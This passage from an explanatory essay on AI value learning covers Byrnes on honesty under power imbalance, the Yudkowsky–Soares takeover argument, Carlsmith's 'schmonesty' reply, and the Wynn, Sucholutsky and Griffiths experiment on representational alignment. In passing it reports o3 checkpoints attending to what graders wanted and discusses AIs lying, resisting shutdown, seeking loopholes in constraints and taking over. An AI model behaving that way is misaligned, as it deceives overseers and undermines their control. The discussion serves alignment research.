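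Differences in design and data challenge the fourth premise most. Byrnes describes a hypothetical AI that works like a brain, and warns that even this AI wouldn't have a human body or grow up in a human culture at human speed. Today's language models differ from people even more. They are trained on an enormous amount of text before any reinforcement learning begins, which could help, because a model that already has a concept of honesty can learn to be guided by it. But that text also discusses rewards and graders. If reward strengthens whatever thoughts came before it, as shard theory proposes, then a model that was thinking about its grader may learn to care about the grader. This may be one reason later checkpoints of o3 paid more attention to what they believed the grader wanted.

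The last objection is that people may be honest mainly because they might be caught. Children spend years among stronger people who notice when they misbehave. An AI that could be sure of escaping detection would then have no reason to be honest. Byrnes replies partly from experience. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but readily disagrees with people who will think less of him for it, which looks more like pride in being honest than fear of disapproval. One person's introspection is weak evidence, though, and people with unchecked power often behave badly. Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. An AI that learned from people's approval might learn to seem honest, which is easier than being honest, so he has more hope for pride that grows out of something the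 AI already likes, such as understanding things.

### How human-like an AI's motives need to be

If it is hard to give an AI human-like motives, it matters whether a safe AI needs them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training. They say the world such an AI most wants would be worthless to people, and a superintelligent AI could take over and create it.

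The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to them in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. He doubts that the drives will be entirely alien, since the models learn human concepts so early. Either way, he argues, engineers only need to build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to do things like lie or resist being shut down, which leaves more room for error than building one whose preferred future is good for people.

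Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI could still be safe if the two concepts also match in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Similarly, an image classifier can misclassify altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person and still recognise ordinary cats in new photographs. Its small errors matter much more if the task is to create the most cat-like image possible, because the optimisation will favour images that exploit them.

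The comparison is reassuring as long as the AI isn't looking for exceptions. Suppose schmonesty wrongly permits one dishonest plan in 1,000. An AI that considers a single dishonest plan will almost certainly reject it, but one that considers 5,000 while searching for a profitable plan has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that schmonesty permits, if the errors are independent. Carlsmith accepts that an AI with long-term goals may look for ways round its constraints, but points out that an AI with an ordinary concept of honesty may do the same and find a harmful plan that involves no lies. He also grants that alien concepts make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives in machines smarter than people.

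### Testing human-like representations

Experiments can partly answer whether human-like concepts help an agent learn values. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) studied representational alignment, which is how closely an agent's judgements of similarity match a person's. If someone tells a robot off for stealing sweets, it should also avoid other actions that the person would consider similar.

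They worked out how errors in similarity affect predictions. In their simplest case, an agent knows the scores $y_0$ and $y_1$ of two actions and predicts the score of a third:

$$\hat y = \frac{c^g\,(y_0 + y_1)}{\sigma^2 + c^p}$$

$c^g$ is the similarity of the new action to each known one, $c^p$ is the similarity of the known actions to each other, and $\sigma^2$ is an action's similarity to itself. Suppose stealing sweets and opening someone's post both score −1, and the agent is considering keeping a lost wallet. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $c^p = 0.5$ and $c^g = 0.6$, it predicts −0.8. If it underestimates $c^g$ by 0.3, it predicts −0.4, rating the action half as bad. If it underestimates $c^p$ by 0.3, it predicts −1.0, which is a smaller error. So it matters more that the agent correctly judges how new actions resemble known ones than how known ones resemble each other.

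Wynn and colleagues first tested this with simulated values. They partly scrambled some agents' similarity judgements, and those agents earned less and took more bad actions. With enough scrambling, the agents did worse than one that used no similarities. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the unscrambled similarities came from the same scores the agents had to learn.

The test with human data is more informative. People rated the morality of 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, on a scale from 0 to 100, and also judged how similar the actions were. The researchers then gave each agent a fixed set of similarities from one of 16 text-embedding models or four GPT models, and ran it in two stages:

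1. For 1,000 turns, the agent chose from random selections of 25 of the actions and learned from a slightly noisy version of the human score.
2. It then chose among the other 25 actions without any further feedback.

Agents with more human-like similarities chose more moral actions in both stages and took fewer immoral ones while still learning. As the theory predicted, similarities between the old and new actions mattered most. A control task in which the reward was the length of the description showed that human-like similarities aren't best for everything.

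This is good evidence that human-like representations can make human values quicker and safer to learn. It doesn't show what an agent will want, because the experimenters gave the agent its goal, which was to earn high scores from human raters. The actions all came from one category of a moral dataset, and the raters were English-speaking internet users in the US, so the results may also depend on a shared culture.

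The researchers repeated the experiment with ten kinds of judgement, including fairness and honesty, using the average of 20 people's ratings for each. More human-like similarities helped with nearly all of them, but made no significant difference to the agent's choices among new actions when the judgement was how difficult an action would be. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends on the individual, and suggest testing whether matching one person's representations would help with such judgements.
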